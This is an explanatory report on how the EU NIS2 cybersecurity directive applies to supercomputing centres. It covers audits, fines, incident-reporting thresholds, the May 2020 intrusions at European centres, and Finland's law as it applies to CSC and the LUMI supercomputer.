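Under Article 20, an organisation's management body must approve the security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Its members must take training, and national law must allow them to be held liable if the organisation breaches Article 21. The management body is normally the board at a state-owned company. At a university it could be the rector's office or a governing council, depending on national law and the university's statutes. In either case, the management body cannot delegate approval of the measures to the head of the computing department.

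The liability rule is weaker for public institutions because Article 20 does not override national rules on the liability of these institutions, public servants, and elected or appointed officials. A rector who is a civil servant may therefore have protection that the chief executive of a company running an identical supercomputer lacks.

### When an audit is compulsory

A security audit becomes compulsory for a centre when the national authority orders one or national law sets a schedule. NIS2 itself does not require external audits at fixed intervals. Article 32 requires member states to empower their authorities to subject essential entities to "regular and targeted security audits", carried out by an independent body or the authority itself. Belgian law, for example, requires essential entities to undergo regular conformity assessments. Elsewhere, an essential centre might go years without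 an audit, because Article 31 allows authorities to focus on the organisations they consider most at risk.

An authority can order a targeted audit of an essential entity based on a risk assessment by the authority or the entity, or on other information about risk. It can also order an ad hoc audit on grounds "including" a significant incident or an infringement, so the directive allows other grounds too.

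The authority can order a targeted audit of an important entity only once it has "evidence, indication or information" that the entity is not complying. This threshold is low, so a credible complaint from a user might be enough.

Under NIS2, the audited organisation pays for a targeted audit by an independent body, unless the authority decides otherwise in a "duly substantiated" case. The directive has no cost rule for regular or ad hoc audits, or for audits an authority carries out itself, so national law has to settle who pays for them.

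The table shows the powers that every member state must give its authorities. National law may add others.

| | Essential entity | Important entity |
|---|---|---|
| When the authority may act | At any time, including random checks | After a sign of non-compliance |
| On-site inspections and security scans | Yes | Yes |
| Regular audits | Yes | Not required |
| Targeted audits | Yes | Yes |
| Ad hoc audits | Yes | Not required |
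| Officer to monitor compliance | Yes | Not required |
| Temporary ban on a chief executive | Yes, after other orders fail | Not required |
| Maximum fine must be at least | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €7 million or 1.4% of turnover |

### Orders and fines

An authority that finds a breach of the rules can issue a warning, give binding instructions with a deadline, order the organisation to carry out an auditor's recommendations, or make it publish details of the breach.

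If such orders don't work on an essential entity, the authority can set a final deadline. If the entity misses it, the authority can suspend a certification or authorisation for the service, or ask the competent body to do so, and it can ask for a temporary ban on the chief executive or legal representative. Research centres do not normally need a licence to run a supercomputer, so there may be little to suspend. The suspension and the ban end once the organisation complies, and neither applies to public administration entities.

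Article 34 fines apply to breaches of the security duties in Article 21 or the reporting duties in Article 23. Each country sets its own maximum fine, which must be at least the level shown in the table. That level is the fixed amount or the percentage of the worldwide turnover of the undertaking to which the organisation belongs, whichever is higher. In both classes, the percentage gives the higher figure only when turnover exceeds €500 million. An essential centre with an annual turnover of €60 million could therefore in principle face a fine of €10 million, a sixth of its turnover.

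A fine near the maximum is unlikely for a first offence. The authority must take into account how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate or negligent, what damage it caused, and how well the people responsible cooperated. Failing to report or remedy a significant incident always counts as serious, as does obstructing an audit that the authority ordered after finding an infringement. If a data protection authority has already fined the centre for the same conduct, the NIS2 authority cannot add a second fine, though it can still issue orders.

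Member states may decide whether to fine public administration entities, but hardly any supercomputing centres count as such entities. Under the directive's wording, a publicly funded centre that counts as a cloud or data centre provider can be fined like a private one.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate proves

Some centres, including CSC in Finland, are certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for managing information security. The standard requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose security controls, assign responsibilities and keep reviewing whether its security management system works. An independent certification body audits the organisation, and the certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

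The certificate shows that auditors found a working management system within the scope printed on it, which the organisation chooses. That scope could include the data centre building and its operations staff but exclude the supercomputer's login service, whereas Article 21 covers all the systems the organisation uses for its work. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore read the scope first, then the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out.

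Even a certificate with a wide scope does not prove compliance with NIS2. The standard lets an organisation decide how much risk it will accept, while NIS2 also requires it to consider the effects on its users and on society. The certificate also does not show that the board has taken the required training or that the centre can send an early warning to an authority within 24 hours.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is still useful evidence of compliance. The Commission based the Implementing Regulation partly on ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, so a certified centre will already have many of the policies and records it needs. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published guidance that maps the regulation's requirements to the standard. Under Article 25 of NIS2, member states must encourage the use of international standards, and authorities must consider "approved certification mechanisms" when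 they choose a penalty. Belgium presumes that an essential entity complies if it has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with a suitable scope, although NIS2 itself contains no such presumption.

### The amendment proposal of January 2026

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed amending NIS2 as part of a package with a new Cybersecurity Act. The amendment would add a new size class, the small mid-cap, which could move some large centres from the essential to the important category.

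The proposal does not change the rules on research and education, including the option in Article 2(5). It adds digital identity wallets and undersea data cables, among other things, to the directive's scope. The European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists healthcare, electricity, hydrogen and chemicals as the sectors where the scope needs clarifying.

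The electricity change could still matter to universities. Annex I lists electricity producers, and the EU definition it uses covers anyone who generates electricity. Read literally, that includes a university with rooftop solar panels, even if its computing falls outside NIS2. The proposal would cover only producers with a total capacity above one megawatt. This would exclude most rooftop panels, but a campus with its own gas-fired heat and power plant could be above the limit.

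Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, argues that such selective corrections leave the directive too broad. It wants a general rule that activities forming only an "insignificant ancillary part" of an organisation's business do not bring the organisation under NIS2. This rule would help a university that sells a little computing time to companies, but the Commission's proposal does not include it.

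For centres covered as cloud or data centre providers, the proposal's largest change is that member states could no longer add technical requirements for organisations already under an implementing regulation. A Finnish and a German cloud provider would then have the same technical requirements. Research institutes and universities outside the Implementing Regulation would still face national differences, unless the Commission wrote requirements for them too. Under the proposal, the Commission would regularly assess whether other sectors need such rules.

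The proposal would also give certification a legal effect that ISO/IEC 27001 lacks under the directive. An organisation could have its "cyber posture" (its overall state of security) certified under a European scheme. If the certificate demonstrated compliance with the relevant requirements, authorities could no longer order regular or targeted audits on the points it covered. They could still inspect the organisation and, if it was an essential entity, order ad hoc audits. An important entity with a certificate covering all the requirements would face almost no audits, because the directive does not provide for ad hoc audits of important entities.

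No centre can get such a certificate yet. The Finnish Government's *Valtioneuvoston kirjelmä eduskunnalle ehdotuksista Euroopan parlamentin ja neuvoston kyberturvallisuusasetukseksi (CSA2)* (2026), a letter to the Finnish parliament about the package, notes that only one European certification scheme was in use when the Commission published its proposals, with four more in preparation. That scheme certifies products. ENISA would have twelve months from the Commission's request to draft a new scheme. The letter describes certification as voluntary unless other rules require it, and the NIS2 proposal would let member states make the certificate compulsory.

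ENISA would also keep a register of all essential and important entities, whereas its current register covers mainly digital providers. It would assess the risks from organisations that serve several countries, and could recommend that national authorities examine one of them jointly. It might recommend this for a centre with users across Europe, but the national authorities would still decide whether to do it.

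The proposal is still going through the EU's legislative process. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, said that governments would start examining the NIS2 amendments at the end of that month, after months of work on the new Cybersecurity Act. Several governments had asked the Council's lawyers whether the legal basis was appropriate. Markéta Gregorová of the Green group is leading the work in the European Parliament. Member states would have twelve months to transpose the directive after it enters into force, so centres are unlikely to see any effect before 2028.

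The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that governments had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal that would simplify incident reporting under NIS2 and other laws (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, reported on 3 December that governments had dropped the power to label whole countries as security risks from the new Cybersecurity Act. Regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban equipment they considered dangerous. The plan mainly targets transport, energy and telecommunications, but a ban that reached digital infrastructure could also limit which hardware a supercomputing centre may buy.

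## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

Under Article 23 of NIS2, a covered centre must report a significant incident to a public body in three stages, starting with a short warning within 24 hours. This duty applies to both essential and important entities. The warning requires very little information, so the authorities can alert others while the centre is still working out what happened.

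Each country decides whether centres report to the national CSIRT (computer security incident response team), which helps organisations deal with attacks, or to the authority that supervises them. An authority that receives a report must pass it to the CSIRT.

### The three reports

| Report | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the centre becomes aware of the significant incident | Whether the centre suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether the incident could affect other countries |
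| Incident notification | 72 hours after the centre becomes aware | Updates, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available technical traces that would help others recognise the intruder |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | A detailed description, the likely threat or root cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border impact |

A centre that sends its early warning after 20 hours has 52 hours left for the notification, because both deadlines run from the same moment. The CSIRT or authority can ask for an intermediate report. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the centre sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month after dealing with the incident.

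*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* explains when the reporting period starts for cloud, data centre and similar providers. A provider that notices something suspicious, or hears about it from a customer or a journalist, must assess it in a timely manner. The period starts when the provider becomes "aware" of a significant incident, which means it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. An alarm alone therefore does not start the period, but a centre cannot gain time by leaving the alarm unexamined. An authority would probably interpret "aware" the same way for a research institute, since the word comes from the directive.

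The CSIRT or authority should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible. It advises on countermeasures if the centre asks, and explains how to report the incident to the police if it suspects a crime. The "mere act of notification" does not increase the centre's liability, but the centre can still be held liable if its report reveals that it neglected its security duties.

Where appropriate, a centre must also tell its users about a significant incident that is likely to disrupt the service. If there is a significant threat, such as thieves stealing login keys at other centres, a covered centre must tell the users who might be affected how to protect themselves, even if nobody has broken into its own machine. It must meet both duties "without undue delay", but there is no limit in hours. Neither duty clearly requires a centre to tell a research group that an intruder copied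 the group's files while the service ran normally.

### When an incident is significant

Under Article 23(3), an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable material or non-material damage to other people or organisations. A blocked login attempt does not have to be reported, because an incident must compromise data or a service. A centre may voluntarily report a "near miss", which NIS2 defines as an event that could have compromised data or a service but did not.

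A centre covered only as a research organisation or an education institution has to work with this general definition, unless national law adds detail. For cloud and data centre providers, the Implementing Regulation gives an exhaustive list of criteria, though national law may be stricter. Under Article 3, an incident at any of these providers is significant if it involves:

- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower
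- the exfiltration (copying out) of the provider's own trade secrets
- a person's death
- considerable damage to a person's health
- successful, unauthorised and suspectedly malicious access that could cause severe operational disruption.

The first four criteria also apply if the incident could have had that result but did not. Smaller incidents count as a single incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent cause and jointly exceed the financial threshold. Scheduled maintenance never counts as a reportable incident.

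Articles 7 and 8 add criteria for each type of service. A centre that provides both has to check both columns.

| Event | Cloud computing service (Article 7) | Data centre service (Article 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outage | More than 30 minutes | Any length |
| Limited availability | More than an hour, for more than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller | More than an hour, for any number of users |
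| Suspectedly malicious breach of data integrity, confidentiality or authenticity | Always | Always |
| Other breach of data integrity, confidentiality or authenticity | If it affects more than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller | No separate criterion |
| Compromised physical access to the data centre | No separate criterion | Always |

The 5% threshold for financial loss applies to centres with a turnover below €10 million. For a centre with a turnover of €4 million, the threshold would be €200,000. Overtime, forensic experts, replacement hardware and lost revenue count towards the loss, but fines and later security upgrades do not. A centre that gives away its computing time loses no sales during an outage, so it may stay below the threshold even when an expensive machine is idle for a week, though the outage would still meet the availability criteria.

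For a centre with 3,000 account holders, all in the EU, 5% is 150 people, and almost any fault in the shared file system would affect more than that. A service counts as having limited availability if it is "considerably slower" than average. It is less clear whether a longer queue qualifies, because waiting times on a batch machine vary a lot even when nothing is wrong.

The trade secrets criterion covers only secrets "of the relevant entity", so it does not apply if an intruder copies a company's unreleased model checkpoint from a centre's disks. The criterion on malicious breaches could still apply. It concerns data "related to the provision" of the service, a phrase the regulation does not define. The phrase could mean only the data a centre needs to run the service, such as account records, or it could also include the files users store there. On the broader reading, someone who reads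 one project's files with one stolen password causes a reportable incident. That reading seems better for a cloud service, since storing customers' data is part of what it provides, but it could produce many reports.

### The intrusions of May 2020

The break-ins of May 2020 are a good test of these thresholds because they affected so many centres within a few days. DatacenterDynamics listed systems at Stuttgart, Garching, Jülich and the Technical University in Dresden, a cluster at the physics faculty of Ludwig-Maximilians University in Munich, and the Swiss national centre, CSCS. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* added several university clusters in south-west Germany and cited a journalist's count of at least nine attacked supercomputers in Germany. A security researcher claimed that a machine in Barcelona had also gone offline, but this is weaker evidence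 than a statement from the centre itself.

The outages lasted from about ten days to a month. ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, was offline from 11 to 21 May (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*). The supercomputer at Garching kept running jobs, but on 1 June users still could not reach it to collect their results. The two machines at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) returned in mid-June, KIT (2020) reported, and at first users could not log in with SSH keys, which stopped automated work.

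Nobody has publicly established the motive. EGI (2020), a federation of European research computing providers, said cryptocurrency mining malware had affected some of the targeted systems. The University of Edinburgh called reports of mining there "incorrect" in a statement quoted in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), Dieter Kranzlmüller, the director of the Garching centre, said he could neither confirm nor rule out cryptocurrency mining or the theft of coronavirus research. He doubted the theft, partly because the centre had no major coronavirus projects at the time of the first attacks. He also said there was no evidence for reports that the attackers were Chinese.

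James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, suspects the mining may have been camouflage. In his June 2026 slides, *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, he writes that people without access to classified information still do not know what the attack was.

### What the same centres would report today

The Garching incident would have been significant under today's thresholds if the centre counted as a cloud or data centre provider, because users could not reach the machine for more than two weeks. Kranzlmüller also said that someone had "penetrated our systems and manipulated them", which would meet the criterion on malicious breaches if the manipulation affected data needed to run the service. The centre would therefore probably have had to report the intrusion even if it had never disconnected the machine.

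A centre covered as a research organisation would apply only the general definition, but an outage of several weeks would be severe operational disruption by any ordinary reading.

The centre could not avoid reporting the outage by arguing that it had disconnected the machine itself. The regulation exempts scheduled interruptions, and an emergency shutdown is not scheduled. It is less clear whether a centre must report when it disconnects as a precaution and then finds no intruder. The shutdown makes the service unavailable, but it is a response to a threat rather than damage from an attack.

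A cloud or data centre provider reports in the country where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions, even if most of the affected users are elsewhere. A German centre would report to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), if German law covers it.

Edinburgh, Bath and the Swiss centre would have no obligations under NIS2 because they are outside the EU, although other laws may apply to them. The physics cluster in Munich would probably also be exempt if only the university's own staff and students used it and German law did not cover the university for another reason. RWTH Aachen would have had no incident to report because, as far as it knew, its supercomputer was unaffected. If it were covered, it might still have had to warn its users about the threat. Its *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) did warn them on 14 May, advising those with accounts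 at the affected centres to change their passwords.

Davenport's hour-by-hour record shows how the deadlines would work. Suppose the University of Bath were a covered cloud provider in the EU. On the evening of Tuesday 12 May its team knew that someone had gained access from another centre but saw no sign that the intruder had administrator rights. At 15:07 on Wednesday the IT security manager agreed with the system administrator that the machine had been compromised. If the deadlines ran from then, the early warning would be due by 15:07 on Thursday and the notification by 15:07 on Saturday. An authority could argue that they ran from Tuesday evening, because the university already knew about the unauthorised access.

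The team contacted the CSIRT for British higher education on Tuesday afternoon, well inside either deadline. But on Wednesday morning it discovered that its emails about the incident were going to spam. The following Monday, the CSIRT asked for a lot of detail, most of which it already had, and Davenport had to calm an angry team. The machine returned to service on 22 May, although the team still did not know how the intruders had gained administrator rights. The team could still have completed a final report, because NIS2 requires only the threat or root cause that is "likely" to have triggered the incident.

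### CSC's objection to the word "could"

CSC, the Finnish company that operates LUMI, objected to the breadth of the reporting duty before Finland passed its law. In its consultation response of 29 November, *Lausunto* (2023), CSC supported the directive's aims and risk management duties but warned that disruptions posing a potential danger in principle might occur very often. It proposed that an event that had not yet caused harm should count only if it could do so "suurella todennäköisyydellä" ("with high probability").

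CSC's wording would have narrowed the definition only for disruption of the centre's own services and for its own financial losses. An incident that could cause considerable damage to others would still have been reportable, however unlikely the damage was.

The Finnish parliament did not adopt the phrase. Section 11 of Finland's cybersecurity act, *Kyberturvallisuuslaki* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2025), covers any incident that has caused or "voi aiheuttaa" (can cause) a serious disruption. Financial losses must be "huomattavia" (considerable), whereas CSC's version set no minimum for them. The act also adopts the criteria in the Implementing Regulation, so a Finnish cloud provider has to follow those as well.

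Finland probably could not have accepted the proposal, because the directive's wording includes "capable of causing" and member states may make its requirements stricter but not looser. CSC seems to have anticipated this, since it made the proposal conditional on there being enough national leeway.

The objection is partly right. Supercomputing centres face constant login attempts, but failed attempts compromise nothing and so are not incidents. Stolen user accounts are a bigger problem, because even one can let an intruder read confidential files. The criterion on malicious breaches applies as soon as a breach has happened, so a probability test would not remove the reports that follow from reading the criterion broadly. A clearer definition of the data the criterion covers would help more.

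### How warnings reach other centres

Early warning is especially valuable when an attack moves from centre to centre. In 2020 the warning to ARCHER came through its manufacturer, Cray. According to Davenport, Jülich told Cray's German branch, which told the British branch, which told Edinburgh. Simpson and colleagues confirm that Cray and its parent company, HPE, first raised the incident after another site had warned them. This route worked because the centres happened to share a supplier. Davenport rates communication as poor both between countries and within Britain, where some of the larger centres kept information to themselves.

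NIS2 adds an official route for sharing incident reports between countries. When an incident concerns two or more member states, the authority or CSIRT that receives the report must inform the other affected states and ENISA "without undue delay". In Finland, the supervising authority passes the report immediately to the CSIRT and informs the national contact point. The contact point notifies ENISA and the affected countries, and each country then decides whom to tell.

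This route may fail to warn centres the attackers have not yet reached, because the duty is to inform "affected" states and a country where nobody has found an intruder may not look affected. Article 23 also does not require the authorities to contact other supercomputing centres directly. Britain and Switzerland are outside the reporting system, although national CSIRTs may cooperate with their counterparts there. ENISA receives summaries from each country every three months, but these contain anonymised totals and arrive too late to stop an attack that spreads within days.

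Moens lists cross-border sharing of threat intelligence among the "key issues" that NIS2 has not solved for research and education. Threat intelligence is information that helps others spot an attacker, such as a suspicious address or the name of a malicious file. Moens also notes that NIS2 does not recognise international security collaboration within a sector, and points to an information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for research and education, where institutions could exchange such information directly.

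Recognising incidents is a bigger problem than getting permission to share information about them. Finland's act, for example, lets its CSIRT coordinate voluntary sharing of information about incidents, near misses and individual attackers, including among organisations the act does not cover. But a national scheme does not by itself connect the centres in Kajaani and Jülich, and the May 2020 intruders crossed borders because scientists have accounts in several countries.

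### Plans for a single reporting point

A centre may have to report the same break-in more than once. If intruders copy patient data, for instance, the organisation responsible for the data usually has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in addition to any report NIS2 requires. Finland's act requires the cybersecurity authority to tell the data protection ombudsman about such a breach, but the organisation must still send its own notification.

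The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would create a single entry point for these reports, run by ENISA. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". An organisation would submit its information once, and the system would send it to every authority entitled to receive it. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, the triggers, contents and deadlines in Article 23 would stay the same. The proposal would save a centre some paperwork but would not resolve CSC's objection.

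The portal does not exist yet, and its design may change. In March 2026 six governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, circulated a joint paper on it, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (Council of the EU, 2026). In October, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would enter negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission. Until they agree on a law and the portal opens, centres have to use their national reporting channels.

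## Finland: CSC and the LUMI supercomputer

Finland's NIS2 law does not cover universities simply for being universities, but it does cover CSC, which operates LUMI and is owned jointly by the state and those universities. CSC is covered because it provides cloud and data centre services, and its role in research has little bearing on this.

### Two acts that leave universities out

Finland transposed the directive mainly through two acts published on 7 April 2025. The Cybersecurity Act (124/2025 in the Finnish statute book, Suomen säädöskokoelma) covers most NIS2 sectors. *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2025), act 125/2025, covers public administration by adding chapter 4a to the Information Management Act.

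The Cybersecurity Act repeats the directive's definition of a research organisation, including the commercial purpose, and explicitly excludes higher education institutions. Chapter 4a excludes both universities and universities of applied sciences, which offer more vocational degrees. The government's 2024 bill for both acts, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle kyberturvallisuusdirektiivin (NIS 2 -direktiivi) täytäntöönpanoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, identifies only one Finnish organisation that meets the research definition: VTT, a state-owned company whose statutory task includes promoting the commercial use of research.

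Universities still have security duties under the older parts of the Information Management Act, which treats them as public authorities for most purposes. They must take security measures based on risk, match access rights to what each user needs, and protect confidential data they send over public networks. But in the bill the government acknowledged that these older rules contain no duty to report incidents and no real supervision. A Finnish university that loses data from its own cluster may therefore have broken the law, but no cybersecurity authority may have the power to inspect it.

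As under the directive, a university can still come under the Cybersecurity Act by providing cloud or data centre services to others. However, Section 4 exempts an organisation whose listed activity is both occasional and minor ("satunnaista ja vähäistä"). A university that houses a spin-off company's server for one summer would probably be exempt, but one that sells a tenth of its machine time every year probably would not, since regular sales are not occasional. The directive has no general exemption of this kind, so a court might read the Finnish one narrowly.

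| Organisation | Cybersecurity Act | Chapter 4a |
|---|---|---|
| VTT | Covered as a research organisation | Does not apply to companies |
| CSC | Covered as a cloud and data centre provider | Does not apply to companies |
| University whose cluster serves only its own staff and students | Probably outside | Excluded |
| University that regularly provides cloud services to outsiders | Probably covered | Excluded |
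| Ministry | Outside, unless it also works in another listed sector | Covered |

### Why the Cybersecurity Act binds CSC

In a 2025 announcement about its audits, CSC quoted its head of security, Antti Savolainen, as saying, "We are a major player under the NIS2 Directive". "Major player" has no legal meaning in English, but Savolainen was probably referring to the statutory class of essential entities. The Finnish act calls such an entity a "keskeinen toimija", and "keskeinen" can mean central, key or major.

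Under section 27 of the act, an organisation of a type listed in Annex I is an essential entity (keskeinen toimija) if it exceeds the ceilings for a medium-sized enterprise. CSC employs more than 500 people, twice the staff ceiling, so it is an essential entity if any of its services is listed in the annex. It had to tell the authority its class within a month of the act taking effect.

The announcement does not identify the services that bring CSC under the act, but it does list the services that CSC has had certified, and several of them fit the statutory definitions:

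- **cPouta and ePouta** are clouds in which customers run virtual machines, so they clearly count as cloud computing services.
- **LUMI hosting** looks like a data centre service even on the narrow reading that requires customers to bring their own equipment, because the machine belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking.
- **Eduuni and Tiimeri** are online collaboration platforms, and software that customers use over the internet can also count as cloud computing.
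- **Funet**, the national research network, is a weaker basis. The act defines a publicly available communications service as one offered to a group of users that is not limited in advance, while Funet mainly serves universities and research institutions.

The Finnish act does not define "digital service", so it leaves open whether free academic computing counts as one. The answer matters little for CSC, which would probably count as a data centre provider either way.

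Public ownership does not exempt CSC from the act. CSC is a special-assignment company, a Finnish category for state companies with a public task. Some respondents to the 2023 consultation on the draft law asked the government to clarify the position of such companies, according to the transport ministry's summary of the responses (Vauhkonen and Töyrylä-Posio, *Lausuntoyhteenveto*, 2024). The final act applies to any legal person that meets its criteria and has no exemption for special-assignment companies.

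Other respondents found it unclear whether the duties would apply to a whole organisation or only to the part doing the listed activity, and some wanted the narrower scope. Parliament adopted the narrower scope only for municipalities. Section 7 requires any other organisation to manage the risks to the systems it uses in its operations or services. CSC's duties therefore cover LUMI's batch queue, even if a batch queue is not a cloud. The one exception is for defence, national security or law enforcement services, which are automatically exempt from the security and reporting duties.

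### Traficom's powers

Traficom, the Finnish Transport and Communications Agency, supervises CSC. It oversees both digital infrastructure and research organisations, so it would still supervise CSC if a court decided that CSC belonged in the research category. Traficom is also responsible for CSC's services to users abroad, because CSC has its main establishment in Finland.

Section 29 lets Traficom inspect CSC without waiting for an incident. Inspectors may enter the premises, examine documents, equipment and software, and run their own tests. They may also bring in an approved assessment body or an outside expert, which could be useful on a machine as unusual as LUMI. When choosing what to inspect, Traficom must consider how important a system is to the listed activity. It might therefore give cPouta priority over LUMI's batch queue, although hosting LUMI is probably itself a listed activity.

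**Audits.** Traficom's power to order a security audit is narrower. Under section 30, it can do so in only two situations:

1. A significant incident has caused a severe disruption of services or considerable damage.
2. The organisation has seriously neglected its duties.

An incident that could have caused serious harm but did not must still be reported, but it does not justify an audit order. The organisation commissions the audit itself, and Traficom can then require it to carry out the auditor's recommendations if they are reasonable and proportionate.

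These conditions are hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires that authorities also be able to subject essential entities to regular audits. Finland could answer that section 29 makes up for this, since an inspection with an outside assessor can examine much the same things. In practice, CSC could face an inspection at any time but might never receive an audit order unless something goes badly wrong.

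Finland set its maximum fines at the lowest level the directive allows, which is €10 million for an essential entity with CSC's turnover. Finland allows a fine only for intent or gross negligence, so an ordinary mistake in configuring a file system should not lead to one. State authorities and independent public-law institutions are exempt from fines, but CSC is not, because it is a limited company.

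A sanctions board imposes the fine on Traficom's proposal. Each supervisory authority appoints a member to the board, and if a vote is tied, the milder outcome prevails. The government chose this arrangement because parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had objected to single officials imposing very large penalties. In the bill, the government predicted that fines would rarely be necessary, because Traficom can first issue warnings and binding orders and back those orders with a conditional fine.

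Traficom can also bar a board member or chief executive of an essential entity from office for up to five years, but only if the person has repeatedly and seriously breached the management duties. Traficom must first warn the organisation and give it time to correct the problem. Here too, state authorities and similar bodies are exempt, but companies such as CSC are not.

Section 5 has a drafting problem that particularly affects cloud providers. It says that equivalent EU rules, including Commission regulations issued under NIS2, apply in place of the act's chapters on duties, supervision and fines. Read literally, this means the Commission's Implementing Regulation would displace Traficom's powers over CSC without replacing them, because it has no rules on inspections or penalties. Parliament can hardly have intended this. Section 26 requires the authorities to supervise compliance with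 rules issued under the directive, so the sensible reading is that an EU rule replaces only the Finnish provisions on the same subject.

### What CSC has had certified

CSC went through three major external audits in spring 2025, just as the act was taking effect. The most important result was a certificate to the 2022 version of ISO/IEC 27001, after an audit by the certification company Kiwa. According to CSC, the certified management system includes:

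- data centre operations, and ICT and computing platforms
- LUMI hosting
- the cPouta and ePouta clouds
- the PAS long-term storage service and the SAPA platform
- the Eduuni and Tiimeri collaboration platforms
- the Funet network and the Funet Miitti service
- SPE4E, a secure remote working environment.

The certificate's scope is wide, and CSC describes such certificates as rare among supercomputing centres worldwide. How much of LUMI it covers depends on what "hosting" means. In the data centre industry, hosting can mean little more than providing the building, power, cooling and network connection. On that reading, the certificate would leave out LUMI's login nodes, scheduler and file system, where an intruder with a stolen account would look for model checkpoints. But a EuroHPC hosting entity both houses and operates its machine, so "LUMI hosting" could equally mean everything CSC does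 for LUMI. The separate entry for computing platforms might also cover these LUMI systems, or it might cover only CSC's national machines.

The wider reading seems more natural because CSC's formal role is hosting entity. This is still an inference, so a research group with valuable model weights on LUMI should ask CSC for the formal scope statement and the list of controls. Either way, some of CSC's services are outside the certificate, since Savolainen said others would be easy to add later.

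Earlier in 2025, CSC had also renewed its approval under Katakri, the Finnish authorities' tool for assessing whether an organisation can protect confidential information. Nixu Certification, an assessment body approved by the authorities, carried out the audit. The approval covers security management, the physical security of facilities, and "certain data center operations in Espoo and Kajaani". LUMI is in Kajaani, but CSC does not list it among the approved operations, so the approval does not show that LUMI meets the standard for confidential government data.

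CSC expects the ISO certificate to provide much of the evidence that it complies with NIS2. Some respondents to the 2023 consultation wanted the law to refer to international security standards or to treat measures under ISO 27001 as sufficient, but the final act does neither.

### Why Finland chose the minimum scope

The government's general policy was to transpose only the directive's minimum requirements and to use all the leeway it gave member states. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government programme had promised to avoid extra national rules when implementing EU law. The government also said in the bill that companies operating in several countries would benefit if Finnish requirements matched those elsewhere.

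That second argument has little to do with universities, and the government gave different reasons for keeping chapter 4a narrow. It said that public bodies already had to follow the security rules in the Information Management Act and the GDPR, which has its own supervisor. It also said that Traficom should concentrate its resources on the organisations that the directive's drafters considered critical, while other organisations could still report incidents voluntarily.

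The resource argument is not very strong for universities, because the government expected the Cybersecurity Act to cover 2,500 to 5,000 organisations and Finland has fewer than forty universities and universities of applied sciences. The point about existing rules is better, but those rules lack the supervision and mandatory incident reporting that NIS2 would have added. Where the government declines the education option, it does not discuss whether any university research is critical, even though the directive singles out critical research.

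The transport ministry received 123 responses to its draft by the deadline. Several, including CSC's, supported the minimum scope, while others complained that the scope was hard to understand. CSC argued that organisations outside the law could apply its requirements voluntarily, and asked the authorities to help them with training and guidance. It also objected to the breadth of incident reporting and wanted supervision to take place mainly after the event. The minimum scope excluded CSC's university owners, but CSC itself was still covered, and the directive does not allow mainly after-the-event supervision for essential entities.

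The University of Jyväskylä was more critical of the directive itself. It called the boundary around research "keinotekoinen" (artificial) because companies, research institutes and universities work so closely together in cybersecurity research and development. It still accepted the government's decision to follow the directive on this point.

The university's criticism applies at least as well to supercomputing. A researcher in Turku may prepare data on a university server, train a model on LUMI and copy the checkpoints back. CSC must report a significant incident on LUMI to Traficom, but the university normally has no such duty under NIS2 if an intruder copies the same files from its server.

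### The 2026 review

Parliament required a review of the Cybersecurity Act by 31 August 2026. The Ministry of Education and Culture (Opetus- ja kulttuuriministeriö) responded on 15 June to the review's questionnaire, *Kyberturvallisuuslain seuranta ja arviointi* (2026). The ministry is responsible for the universities and represents the state as an owner of CSC. It answered as an organisation outside the Cybersecurity Act, because ministries fall under chapter 4a instead.

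The ministry saw no need to amend the law. It reported low costs and listed management's stronger responsibility and the inspections of essential entities among the benefits. It did not mention the exclusion of universities. Its complaints were that there are several definitions of a significant incident and that keeping a list of an organisation's public internet addresses can be laborious.

The ministry also warned that risk management can weaken when several organisations share responsibility for it. It gave no example, but LUMI would be a good one: an EU body owns the machine, a Finnish company runs it, and its users depend on universities in many countries for their accounts and laptops. Extending the act to Finnish universities would solve only part of that problem. One ministry's answer is also weak evidence of the whole government's view.

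## Germany: the centres at Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching

Germany's three national supercomputing centres probably all fall under the country's NIS2 law because of the computing services they provide, rather than their research. Jülich has said publicly that NIS2 binds it. The conclusion for Stuttgart and Garching is an inference from the text of the law. Stuttgart is harder to classify because its centre is a small part of a large university.

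### Who falls under the BSI Act

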